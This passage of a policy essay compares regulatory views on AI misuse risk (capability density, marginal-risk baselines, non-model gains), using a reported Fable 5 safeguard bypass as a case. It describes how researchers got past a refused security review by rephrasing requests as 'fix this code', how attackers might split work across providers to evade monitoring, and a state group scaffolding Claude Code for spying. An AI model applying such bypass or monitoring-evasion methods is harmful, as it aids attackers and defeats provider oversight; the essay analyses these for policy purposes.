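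European law also refers to generality, but mainly to decide which models it covers. The definition quoted in the European Commission's guidance describes a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the law's articles, says this feature should define such models. The Act's *Recital 110* is closer to the idea of capability density. It says that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and that its autonomy and access to tools also affect them.

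Under the EU's code of practice, however, providers must always assess four specific risks, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber-offence; and harmful manipulation. None of these is a combination of capabilities, although providers must also look for other systemic risks, which could include such a combination.

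### Handovers between stages

Suppose a harmful project has five stages, and one model has a 0.9 probability of completing each. If the stages are independent and a single failure ruins the project, the model has a 0.9^5, or about 0.59, probability of completing all five.

A user who gets the same abilities from five separate tools, each as good at its stage as the single model, has to pass results from one tool to the next four times. A tool that finds a software flaw, for instance, may leave out details that the tool writing the attack needs. If each handover works with a probability of 0.8, the chance of completing the project falls to 0.59 × 0.8^4, or 0.24. But the user might have a good scaffold, which is software that gives models tools and memory, or links several models and passes results between them. If the scaffold raises the probability for each handover to 0.98, the chance of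 completing the project rises to 0.54.

More generally, if a project has *n* stages, each stage succeeds with probability *p* and each handover with probability *h*, the whole project succeeds with probability *p^n* × *h*^(*n*−1). If the single model and the separate tools are equally good at each stage, the single model is more likely to succeed by a factor of 1/*h*^(*n*−1), which is about 2.4 with the poor handovers and only 1.08 with the good scaffold. Because *p* cancels out, the argument depends on how reliable the handovers are.

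| Arrangement | Each stage | Each handover | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.90 | none | 0.59 |
| Separate tools, poor handovers | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Separate tools, poor handovers with one retry | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Separate tools, good scaffold | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Better separate tools, fair handovers | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

These numbers are illustrative, and small changes to them matter a lot. A person who notices that a handover has failed can often try again, and one retry can recover most of the loss. Retrying is more realistic in a cyberattack, where the attacker soon finds out whether a step has worked, than in a laboratory, where a mistake may take weeks to show. Specialised tools may also be better at their own stages. If each succeeds 95% of the time, the separate tools are more likely to succeed than the single model whenever handovers work more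 than about 93.5% of the time.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives some reasons to expect easy handovers. Drexler argued that AI could reach general ability through many narrow services, coordinated by other services, and compared this to how companies divide labour. Organic chemists, financial managers and mechanical engineers work in parallel because they need little of each other's knowledge, and whoever coordinates them needs only a fraction of it. If a harmful project divides this neatly, each handover requires passing on only a few results, and little is lost. An attack on a particular network probably divides less neatly, because what the attacker learns at the start affects every later decision.

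Drexler also pointed out that a system which performs a complicated task inside a black box must reproduce the task's structure there. By this reasoning, a single model has handovers too. It must carry what it found at one stage into the next, and over a long project it may lose track of those findings. The 0.59 in the calculation is correct only if this never happens. If the model's internal handovers also work 98% of the time, it has no advantage over the good scaffold.

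Drexler's doubts about general systems have held up less well. He expected diminishing returns from trying to make a single system cover the full range of human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what generalisation on that scale could mean. The leading models of 2026 cover much of that range, and Anthropic's general models outperformed specialised ones on the virus-shell test. Drexler may therefore have been wrong that narrow services are the natural way to build AI, but his point about handovers does not depend on that prediction.

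Drexler's alternative might look no different to a user. His full system includes a service that coordinates all the others and provides a seamless interface to them. A person using that interface could draw on as many abilities as the user of one dense model, and Drexler acknowledged that such services could empower bad actors.

### When a system becomes a model

The distinction between one model and a system of parts is also unstable, because developers sometimes move functions from separate parts into a single model. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a CSET study, describes several cases. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, combined the two in one network and beat AlphaGo by 100 games to none. It surpassed AlphaGo after 72 hours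 of training on four specialised chips, while AlphaGo had trained for months on 48. The combined network learned more efficiently, but DeepMind had also stopped using human games as training data, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from merging the networks.

Language models have developed in a similar way. Users found that they got better answers if they told a model to reason step by step, and OpenAI then trained its o1 model to do this without being told. Most systems that answer questions from a collection of documents use one component to find the relevant passages and another to write the answer. Researchers with Ant Group, a Chinese company, designed OneGen to do both in one model, and it performed competitively on several benchmarks.

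Schiestle and Imbrie wrote about innovation and did not ask whether merging functions makes misuse easier. Still, their examples suggest that the difficulty of handovers may not last, because a developer can train the next model to do what a scaffold does today. They recommend treating tests of whole systems as an early indicator of what later models will do. When American and British government testers evaluated an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biological research tasks, it outperformed human experts only as part of a larger system. An agency that measured only the model's capability density would have missed that result.

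It can even be hard to say what counts as one model. After the release of GPT-4, observers debated whether it was a single model or a system of eight. Schiestle and Imbrie count several "expert" parts as one model if the developer trains them together with the component that chooses among them, and as a system if the developer trains them separately. A user cannot tell the difference. If a legal duty depended on this distinction, a developer could avoid it by training the parts separately. A workable rule on density would have to cover whatever answers the user's requests, including any scaffold the provider has built around its models.

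### Specialists who might refuse

Projects that need several kinds of expertise usually need several people, any of whom can refuse to help or reveal the project to others. Aguirre gives the example of someone who wants to make new chemical weapons. With enough money, this person could already hire a team of chemists, but it is hard to raise the money, find the chemists and persuade them to do something plainly illegal and dangerous. AI could give a great many people what Aguirre calls "high capability plus high loyalty".

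The risk of exposure grows with the size of the team. If each specialist has a 10% chance of reporting the plan, someone who needs four specialists has a 34% chance of exposure. An AI model that replaced three of the four would reduce that risk to 10%.

But replacing the same three people with three narrow AI tools would do so too, since it would also remove the people who might talk. This is mainly an argument about replacing people with AI, and breadth matters only in certain cases. A specialised tool may need a specialist to run it. For example, a model built to predict protein structures is of little use to someone who does not know which structures to predict or what the results mean. A general model can explain the results and suggest what to do next. One general model could therefore let an untrained person use many narrow tools, which seems to be the best reason to think breadth matters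 here.

A model also cannot fully replace an accomplice, because someone still has to do the laboratory work. A model accessed through its provider may refuse to help, and the provider may notice the requests and report the user, so using one does not necessarily remove the risk of betrayal. Aguirre himself thought that better versions of current safety methods may be enough to keep AI systems out of this role, as long as developers manage access responsibly. He did not think this was true of powerful models that anyone can download and modify, because users can probably remove the built-in safety measures.

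### Many projects at once

A provider can run many copies of a model, so a user can pursue many targets at once. Aguirre imagined an organised crime syndicate with a fully general AI that could "simultaneously hack, impersonate, spy on, and blackmail thousands of victims" while inventing new schemes to make money. He was describing future systems that would match top experts in almost everything. The market research firm IDC applies the same concern to current models in its commentary *Anthropic, Trump, and Fable 5* (2026), arguing that users do not need a model's weights if they can query it, attach tools to it and automate its outputs at scale.

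Narrow tools also work in parallel. A program that can only write fraudulent emails can write a million of them. But each copy of a broad model could carry out a whole project without anyone's help. If a criminal used five separate tools against each of 1,000 companies and spent five minutes on each handover between tools, the 4,000 handovers would take about 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work, even if none of them failed. A dense model would save all of that time, but so would an automated scaffold that connected the separate tools.

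Repetition also changes how much failed handovers matter. Over 1,000 attempts, the single model in the earlier calculation would succeed against about 590 companies and the tools with poor handovers against about 240. Density therefore matters for mass crime, and a provider can address that directly by limiting how many requests each customer can make. Density matters less for an attacker who needs only one success and can easily repeat attempts, at least when a failed attempt does not alert anyone. With ten independent attempts, the separate tools would give such an attacker a 94% chance of at least one success, compared with almost 100% for the single model.

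### When safeguards fail

If a single safeguard protects every sensitive ability in a model, a person who gets past it gains access to all of them. With three such abilities and a 5% chance that the safeguard fails, there is a 5% chance that all three become available. If each ability were in a separate model, and the safeguards failed independently at the same rate, the chance that all three become available would fall to about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one does would rise to about 14%.

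On average, the same number of abilities becomes available in both cases. Sharing a safeguard is therefore worse only if the three abilities do more harm together than they would separately. That may well be true of abilities used in stages of the same attack, but there is less reason to think it is true of unrelated skills in hacking and virology.

The assumption of independence may also be wrong in both directions. A jailbreak that works on one developer's model may work on another's, so spreading abilities over several models gives less protection than the calculation suggests. A single model can also have partly separate safeguards, and Anthropic planned to lift these for different groups of users. The bypass that Amazon reported in June concerned cyberattacks, and there is no public evidence that it released anything about biology. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade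 Intelligence* (2026) describes a possible extension of Anthropic's approach, "capability tiering", in which different countries would receive different versions of the same American AI systems.

In Lawfare, a critic of export controls concedes that if the safeguards on a model like Mythos failed, a hostile actor could gain real advantages against financial and infrastructure systems. But this concession is only about offensive cyber capability, so it supports controlling a model with that one capability at least as well as it supports controlling a model with many.

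Concentrating capabilities in one model can also help the defender. Schiestle and Imbrie describe circuit breakers, a method from researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and their company Gray Swan. The researchers located patterns inside a language model that correspond to harmful behaviour and trained the model to interrupt them. This held up better against attacks than training the model to refuse, and reduced the model's helpfulness relatively little. A developer that improved such a safeguard might protect several fields at once, whereas the makers of separate tools would each have to adopt the improvement.

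### Theft and imitation

Aguirre argued that people will be tempted to leak or steal an expensive and powerful system, and that regulators should expect even closed models to spread unless there is very high assurance that they will stay secure. Density strengthens this argument because a thief who copies the weights of a dense model gets all its abilities at once and can run it without the provider's monitoring. If five of those abilities were split among models at five companies, the thief would have to steal all five models to get them.

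The comparison assumes that all six models are equally well protected. One company with a very valuable model may spend more on security than five companies with less valuable ones. A thief who wanted only one ability would then have an easier target among the five. Density is a good reason to require strong security for a model's weights, but spreading the same abilities over more companies may not make theft rarer.

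Imitation is a weaker reason to worry about capability density. IDC notes that a model made by distillation operates outside the original provider's safeguards, but its makers have to collect the original model's answers on each subject they want to copy. Training a model on millions of answers about programming will probably teach it little about biological viruses. More people have a reason to imitate a model with many abilities, but they don't each get all of those abilities by doing so.

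### One provider to watch

The main reply to the density argument is that a single provider is also a single place to detect and stop misuse. Someone who uses one callable model for all five stages of a project leaves a record of the whole project with one company. If they use five tools from five companies, each company sees only a fragment, which may look harmless. A request to find flaws in a program is routine, but it looks suspicious when the same customer has just asked how to launder a ransom payment.

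Shevlane and colleagues recommended several of the controls that make this possible, though they did not compare one model with many. They wanted developers to monitor a model's behaviour with the help of AI, to have systems that can quickly disable its actions, and to be able to change or end a deployment at any time. Anthropic showed how fast a provider can act in June, when it withdrew Fable 5 worldwide within hours.

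The earlier calculation gives a rough estimate of how good the monitoring must be. With poor handovers, separate tools succeed 24% of the time and the single model 59%, so the provider would have to stop about 59% of harmful projects to cancel the single model's advantage. With a good scaffold, separate tools succeed 54% of the time, and the provider would have to stop only about 8%. If the separate tools had no monitoring, an attacker with a good scaffold would be more likely to succeed with them than with the single model, even if the single model's provider stopped only one harmful project in ten.

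A careful attacker could also divide the work among several accounts or providers to avoid leaving a complete record. But this brings back the handovers that a dense model was supposed to remove. If handovers are difficult, the attacker has to choose between dividing the work, which lowers the chance of success, and keeping it together, which raises the chance of detection. If they are easy, the attacker can evade a provider's monitoring more easily, but a dense model also gives the attacker little advantage.

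Drexler emphasised a different safety advantage of separate services. Their developers can have independent systems review each other's work, compare rival proposals and search for faults. A single provider that checks its model with another copy of the same model may miss mistakes that both copies make. Independent checks help someone trying to build a safe system, but they do little to stop an attacker, who can leave out the tools that do the checking.

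None of this applies once someone has downloaded open weights or stolen closed ones, because the provider can no longer monitor use. The reply about monitoring therefore works best for models that users access through a provider, which are the models that arguments about capability density usually concern.

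## The view that only the risk a model adds should count

Supporters of a third view, the incremental-risk approach that Hoefer described, would count only the risk a model adds. This added risk, often called marginal risk, is the harm the model makes possible beyond what people could already do. Suppose officials stop criminals from using one company's model to find software flaws, and the criminals find the same flaws with another company's model. Officials have prevented no harm, but the first company's honest customers have lost a useful tool.

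The argument for this view weighs the drawbacks of restricting a model against the benefit. Officials can usually foresee the drawbacks, such as lost sales and slower software repair. The benefit is the harm prevented, which is the harm people would do with the model minus the harm they would do with the best substitute. If the substitute is equally good and equally easy to get, the benefit is zero, however dangerous the ability is.

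A rule based on added risk would also cover fewer models than most capability thresholds. Hoefer worried that nearly every frontier model has some sensitive ability, but far fewer models let people do serious harm they could not do before.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) would usually set limits on added risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. They would express the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The distinction between added and total risk matters less for dangers that AI creates, such as a model escaping human control, because without AI that risk would be zero.

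### The defence of Fable 5

Anthropic used this reasoning in June when it said that other public models could find, without any bypass, the flaws that the reported bypass had exposed. It added that those flaws were already known, and that none of the bypasses disclosed to it gave "Mythos-specific uplift". Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance when a model helps, so Anthropic meant that none of these bypasses gave anyone help that only its strongest models could give.

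Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounties, made a different argument. Anthropic had privately shown her the research on the bypass, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted, and asked for a security review. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

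Moussouris argued that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. A programmer has to find a flaw before repairing it, and then needs a test to confirm the repair works. The test often has to trigger the flaw in the old version, so it can also show an attacker where to start. She concluded that the government was harming defenders "while doing nothing to impede attackers", who could turn to foreign and open-weight models.

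Her first point is stronger than her conclusion. If finding and fixing flaws are inseparable, restricting a model also hinders the people who fix them, a harm that a simple count of attacks leaves out. But this doesn't show that the model helps attackers only a little. Most dangerous abilities have legitimate uses, so the argument on its own would exempt nearly all of them. A developer that cannot separate attack from defence inside a model can still choose its users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, though this excludes many defenders. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement by a group that has run public tests of AI safeguards, notes that many of the independent programmers who rely on AI to repair flaws quickly are not American citizens.

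The security experts' open letter combined both arguments. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, led the group, which addressed the letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that the signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They argued that the bypass had only let people review code for security problems, which they could also do with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, or Kimi 2.7, an open-source Chinese model. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* adds that the government did not restrict OpenAI's Daybreak, although Daybreak offers similar help with finding and patching flaws.

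These comparisons cover what the researchers got out of Fable 5 and give little evidence of what the underlying model could do with its safeguards completely removed. Stamos himself drew this distinction, saying that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). The letter's claim that the models were "not uniquely good" is therefore much more convincing for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5, and the order covered both.

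Safeguards can also fail later. Officials reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could get past them, foreign adversaries could too. Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Neither side published a full estimate of Fable 5's added risk, which would include the chance of such a jailbreak multiplied by the harm that would follow before Anthropic stopped it.

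### Added risk in official guidance and company policy

The Commerce Department had already endorsed this kind of comparison in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines. The draft came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the department that houses CAISI. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), summarizes the approach as asking what risk the model creates beyond that of the tools a person already has.

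To measure the risk a model adds, a tester first specifies a harmful outcome and the kind of person who might attempt it. The tester then works out what that person already has, which obstacle the model removes, and how much faster, larger or more reliable the attempt becomes. Finally, the tester records the obstacles that remain and checks whether the same ability also helps defenders. CSIS compares the person's resources to a partly built ladder, where a model is dangerous if it adds the rungs that person was missing.

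The result therefore depends on who uses the model. The foreign military intelligence services that worried Lutnick already employ skilled hackers. They may learn much less from a model than a petty criminal would, although it could still let them attack more targets at once.

OpenAI uses added risk for another purpose, to decide when it may weaken its own safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, reproduces the provision. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for that capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards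 more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

OpenAI thus uses two baselines. A rival's release can change what OpenAI has to do about a model but not whether the model counts as High in biology, because the baseline for that classification is fixed at 2021.

Williams and colleagues found explicit or implied references to competitors' models in the policies of at least six companies. Meta's went furthest. Under its February 2025 policy, a model met the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither would meet the threshold, because the attack could happen with the other. Courts have faced a similar problem when a worker was exposed to asbestos at several mines and the exposure at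 any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator can argue that its own conduct made no difference, but some jurisdictions hold every operator liable.

### Calculating added risk

Anterola and colleagues express added risk as a formula. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year (*N*) by the probability that an attempt succeeds (*P*) and the average harm from a success (*h*). They do this once with the model and once without it, and subtract. They then multiply the result by a factor (*s*) for how openly the developer releases the model:

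added harm = *s* × [(*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h*₁) − (*N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀)]

The subscript 1 means with the model and 0 means without it. The factor *s* is 1 for a model that anyone can call through a public API, higher for open weights, and lower for restricted access.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, each success costs the victim $1 million, and *s* is 1. Without AI, 2% of attempts succeed, so the annual harm is $20 million. If a new model raises the success rate to 5%, the harm rises to $50 million, so the model adds $30 million. But if criminals already had a substitute that gave them a 4.5% success rate, the annual harm was already $45 million, and the new model adds only $5 million. The model's abilities are the same in both cases, so a rule based on capability would treat the two cases alike.

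The $5 million figure assumes that every criminal knows about the substitute and can switch to it easily. Williams and colleagues doubt that this is always true. Malicious users may not know which model would help them most, and moving from a hosted model to one they have to run themselves takes skill and equipment. If only half of the attempts would otherwise have used the substitute, the harm without the new model would be $32.5 million, and the new model would add $17.5 million. The availability of a substitute is therefore weak evidence that a new model adds little harm, unless the relevant people would use the substitute. The calculation also assumes that people use one model or the other, but two models with different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone.

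### The main estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to a hypothetical case in which anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview through a public API. Their central estimate is $67.9 billion of added harm a year.

They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They divided this among ten kinds of attack, and assumed for each how many more attempts AI would bring and how many of those would succeed. For example, they assumed 80 million phishing attempts without AI, each costing $10,000 if successful. They assumed AI would add 20% more attempts and that 12% of these would succeed, causing $19.2 billion of extra harm. For intrusions into company networks, they used a test in which AI agents attempt a simulated 32-step attack. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten runs.

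This method counts only the additional attacks. Under the same assumptions, raising the success rate of the existing 80 million phishing attempts from 10% to 12% would add another $16 billion. The estimate also leaves out the benefit Moussouris emphasised, which is that AI helps defenders. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if defensive AI cancelled three quarters of the added harm from phishing, email fraud and other common crimes, the total would fall to about $30.7 billion.

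The way a developer releases the model has a much larger effect:

| Release | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with strong safeguards | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues guessed the factors behind this table and most of the other inputs. The $500 billion starting figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every estimate changes in proportion to it. They are confident only that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year.

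Even that conclusion depends on a baseline without AI, and supporters of the added-risk view would often choose a different one. By the same method, a model at the level of GPT-5.5 adds $55.9 billion, so Mythos Preview adds $12 billion if GPT-5.5 is the baseline, less than a fifth of the headline figure. All of that difference comes from the simulated attack, which GPT-5.5 completed in two runs out of ten. Ten runs for each model are too few to be confident that one is better. Mythos Preview completed only three of ten in an earlier evaluation, which would reduce the difference to $3 billion.

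The estimate also fits poorly with the stated reason for the June order. The two most sophisticated classes of attacker, which include states, account for only about $0.25 billion of the $67.9 billion. That small share rests on an assumption by Anterola and colleagues that a model at this level would not help such attackers much. Someone defending the order as a way to keep a military advantage from China or Russia would have to challenge that assumption or argue that annual financial damage is the wrong measure.

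### Why there is no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and could not produce a number they were willing to defend. In cybersecurity, records of past crimes give at least a rough idea of how often attacks happen, how often they succeed and what they cost. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that experts can only estimate these quantities, and nobody can check the estimates against events.

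The difficulty is greater because such a project has a series of stages, from choosing an agent to releasing it, whose probabilities of success multiply. Current models help most with information, while the hardest stages require materials and practical laboratory skill. If a model doubles the chance of success at an easy early stage, it doubles the chance for the whole project, but a very small chance may still be very small after doubling. Anterola and colleagues caution that there may be several routes through some of the hard stages, and that automated laboratories are making those stages easier.

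They found no test that covers the whole sequence, has been validated by several organisations, and still leaves room for models to improve. They also lacked expert estimates of how much AI helps at the hardest stages, though trials comparing people with and without a model provide some evidence on the easier ones. Without these figures, requiring officials to prove added risk before acting on biology could prevent them from acting at all. Supporters of capability thresholds would say this is a reason not to put the burden of proof on officials. The lack of a reliable figure doesn't show whether the risk is high or low.

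### A reported rule tied to Chinese models

In July 2026 the Washington Post reported that the US government and the AI industry were discussing a release rule for open-weight models based directly on added risk. Leading Chinese open models would be the reference line, and an American company might get a simpler release process for an open model no more capable than those. The report rests on a single anonymous source, according to *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor*, an analysis of the story. Nobody has published a draft, the White House has not confirmed the discussions, and it is unclear which abilities officials would compare.

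The rule has a clear rationale, whether or not officials were considering it. The US government cannot recall a Chinese model's weights, so blocking an equally capable American model would do little to keep people from getting that capability, and American developers would lose customers to Chinese competitors. Export law has long included a similar question, known as foreign availability.

A new model could add risk even if it scored the same as an existing one, since it might be cheaper to run, more reliable or easier to use for harm. The rule would also let Chinese developers decide how much scrutiny American models receive. Each time a Chinese company released a stronger model, the threshold for scrutiny would rise, even if the new abilities were dangerous and nobody had prepared for them.

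The choice of reference model also matters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a proposal for grading open-weight releases, would compare each one with the best closed models instead. A release that exceeded them would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that matched them would need standard tests, and one well below them would need only light measures. But an open model that only equals the closed ones could still add considerable risk, because its developer cannot monitor or withdraw it. In the estimate above, Anterola and colleagues assume that open weights do twice the harm of a public API. Comparing a release with other open models is a better way to find out what it would add.

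### The moving baseline

The best reply to the added-risk view comes from supporters of capability thresholds, who argue that each dangerous release shifts the baseline and so lowers the standard for the next. This can happen even if each release adds only a little risk.

In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts a year, each causing $1 million of harm if it succeeds, a regulator might block any model that adds more than $5 million of annual harm. If ten companies release models one after another, and each model raises the success rate by 0.3 percentage points over the last, then each adds $3 million and is allowed. After the tenth release, the success rate has risen from 2% to 5%, and annual harm has risen by $30 million. The regulator would have blocked a single model that caused the same increase.

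Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, warn of this outcome. They distinguish a pre-AI baseline, which is a comparison with a world before modern AI, from a post-AI baseline, which is a comparison that includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed company policies and found that developers did not consistently say which baseline they used.

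Small steps are also hard to detect. If testers made 1,000 attempts without a new model and 1,000 with it, chance alone would typically change the difference between the two groups by six or seven successes, while the model in the example adds only three. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.3%, they would need roughly 37,000 attempts in each group, compared with about 600 for a rise from 2% to 5%. A regulator who required a detectable increase at each step might therefore never find one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a "substantial" increase as one "greater than detectable", but it recommends measuring the increase against standard tools such as internet search. It rejects using all available models as the baseline because some widely available ones already lack adequate safeguards.

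Other industries avoid the problem partly because their baselines usually improve. European transport regulators apply a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions it as a principle related to marginal risk. The standard for new trains rises as trains become safer, but a standard based on existing AI models falls if those models become more dangerous. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

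Expected releases can have the same effect as actual ones. Koessler and colleagues point out that if companies count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits this only a little, because if every other company were only slightly more protective than the least careful one, that company would in effect set the standard for all of them.

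Comparison with rivals makes even less sense for accidents. *Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post, dismisses the idea of marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems, and gives the analogy of a badly secured virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. The post is right that other dangerous laboratories would not excuse this one, but neither would a correct calculation of added risk. A second laboratory with the same independent risk would raise the monthly risk from 1% to almost 2%, adding nearly as much as the first. A substitute reduces added risk only if people would use it in place of the new model. This is often the case when a criminal chooses a tool, but the existence of one model that might escape control does not make another less likely to escape.

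### Fixing the date of comparison

An obvious remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. A regulator could compare every model with the tools available in, say, 2021, as OpenAI already does for biology. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) similarly starts from the risk without any language models, estimated from past incidents and expert judgement. Anterola and colleagues would likewise calculate the normal pace of AI progress from a fixed period. If they kept updating that period, progress could accelerate for years without appearing to break the trend.

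In the example, a fixed baseline would catch the problem at the second model. By then the success rate would be 2.6%, and the total increase since the baseline date would be $6 million, which is over the limit. The regulator would also be looking for larger differences, which much smaller tests can detect.

A fixed baseline has the drawback that it no longer measures how much harm a restriction would prevent. Blocking the second model would prevent $3 million of harm, not the $6 million measured from the fixed baseline. A later model that added no risk would also fail the test, because it would be as dangerous as those already on the market. In practice, a fixed baseline makes the added-risk rule close to a capability threshold, which also tends to cover more models each year. The conditions at the fixed date also become harder to reproduce over time, because testers can stop participants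 from using AI but cannot easily give them the internet of 2021.

Much of this conflict disappears if the baseline depends on what the decision-maker can control. A company cannot withdraw its rival's model, so it has some reason to treat that model as given. A government with power over both companies could restrict both models, so it would be wrong to excuse each because of the other. By this test, the open letter's reference to Kimi 2.7 was a better objection to the June order than Anthropic's reference to GPT-5.5. The US government could have restricted GPT-5.5 too, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It could not have recalled copies of a Chinese open model. How much that matters depends on how closely and how soon such models match the American ones.

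A regulator could also use both baselines. It would track and limit the total increase in harm since a fixed date, then look at each model's own addition to decide which restrictions would keep the total within the limit. Alaga and Chen recommend a similar approach, in which developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total before it becomes unacceptable. With a shared limit of $5 million, the first company in the example could release its model as it is, the second would need safeguards that cut its addition from $3 million to $2 million, and the third would have to add nothing. Companies would then have a reason to release before others used up the limit, unless the regulator divided it among them.

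## The view that companies, systems or users should be controlled instead

The three views so far disagree about which models are dangerous, but they all begin by testing a model. Other writers think this is the wrong starting point, and would instead attach duties to the companies that build models, the people who get access to them, or what those people do with them. Someone who wants to break into a network combines a model with tools, data, computing power and time, and testing the model alone may not show what the combination can do.

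### Gains that do not come from the model

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sets out the technical case against relying on model tests. Nine of its 11 authors work at Google DeepMind and two at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). A model gains most of its ability from pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns from enormous amounts of text, and from standard further training. Goemans and colleagues call any improvement from another source a "non-model gain".

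Inference gain comes from letting a model use more computation when it answers, for example by reasoning longer or producing and combining many answers. With one such technique, the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. DeepSeek-V3.2, another open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process).

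Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, elaborate prompts and scaffolds that link several copies. Google's Big Sleep, a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a zero-day. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for a spying campaign. A scaffold costs far less than a training run, and anyone can copy it once its design is known.

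Asset gain comes from assets the developer and its testers never had, such as classified data on software flaws, unpublished research on pathogens or specialised military hardware. Outsiders cannot measure it because the assets are secret. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance by as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training computation would have, but this is only a hint of what secret data might do. Governments are the most likely to hold such assets, so asset gain is directly relevant to Lutnick's stated worry about foreign military intelligence.

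A model below a capability threshold can be part of a system that exceeds it. Suppose the threshold is a 50% chance of writing a working exploit for a given flaw, and a model succeeds in 10% of single attempts. An attacker can run each exploit to see whether it works, and try again if it doesn't. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If a debugger also raises the success rate of each attempt to 20%, four attempts give a 59% chance, with no change to the model. But attempts are not always independent, and a model that lacks essential knowledge may fail every time.

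A commercial product meant to work in roughly this way appeared in June. *Sakana Fugu*, an announcement by the Japanese company Sakana AI, describes a system that divides tasks among other companies' models. It says that the stronger version, Fugu Ultra, matched Fable 5 and Mythos Preview "without the risk of export controls". The results in The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* are uneven. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, Fugu Ultra scored 73.7, compared with 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the three underlying models listed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, it scored only 0.2 points higher than Opus 4.8, and on two tests with long inputs it did slightly worse than GPT-5.5.

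None of these tests measures a dangerous ability. The promise about export controls is also doubtful, because American companies make all three underlying models, and the Commerce Department could have written to those companies too.

Critics of the argument from non-model gains can point out that the best-known scaffolds, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. If a weak model limits what any scaffold can achieve, the model is still the best place to intervene. Goemans and colleagues reply that as cheap models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of ability, even if frontier models remain the most capable. They want other controls to complement model tests, not replace them. Google DeepMind has some interest in this conclusion, since it would shift some responsibility from model developers to the companies that build products on their models.

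### Duties on large developers

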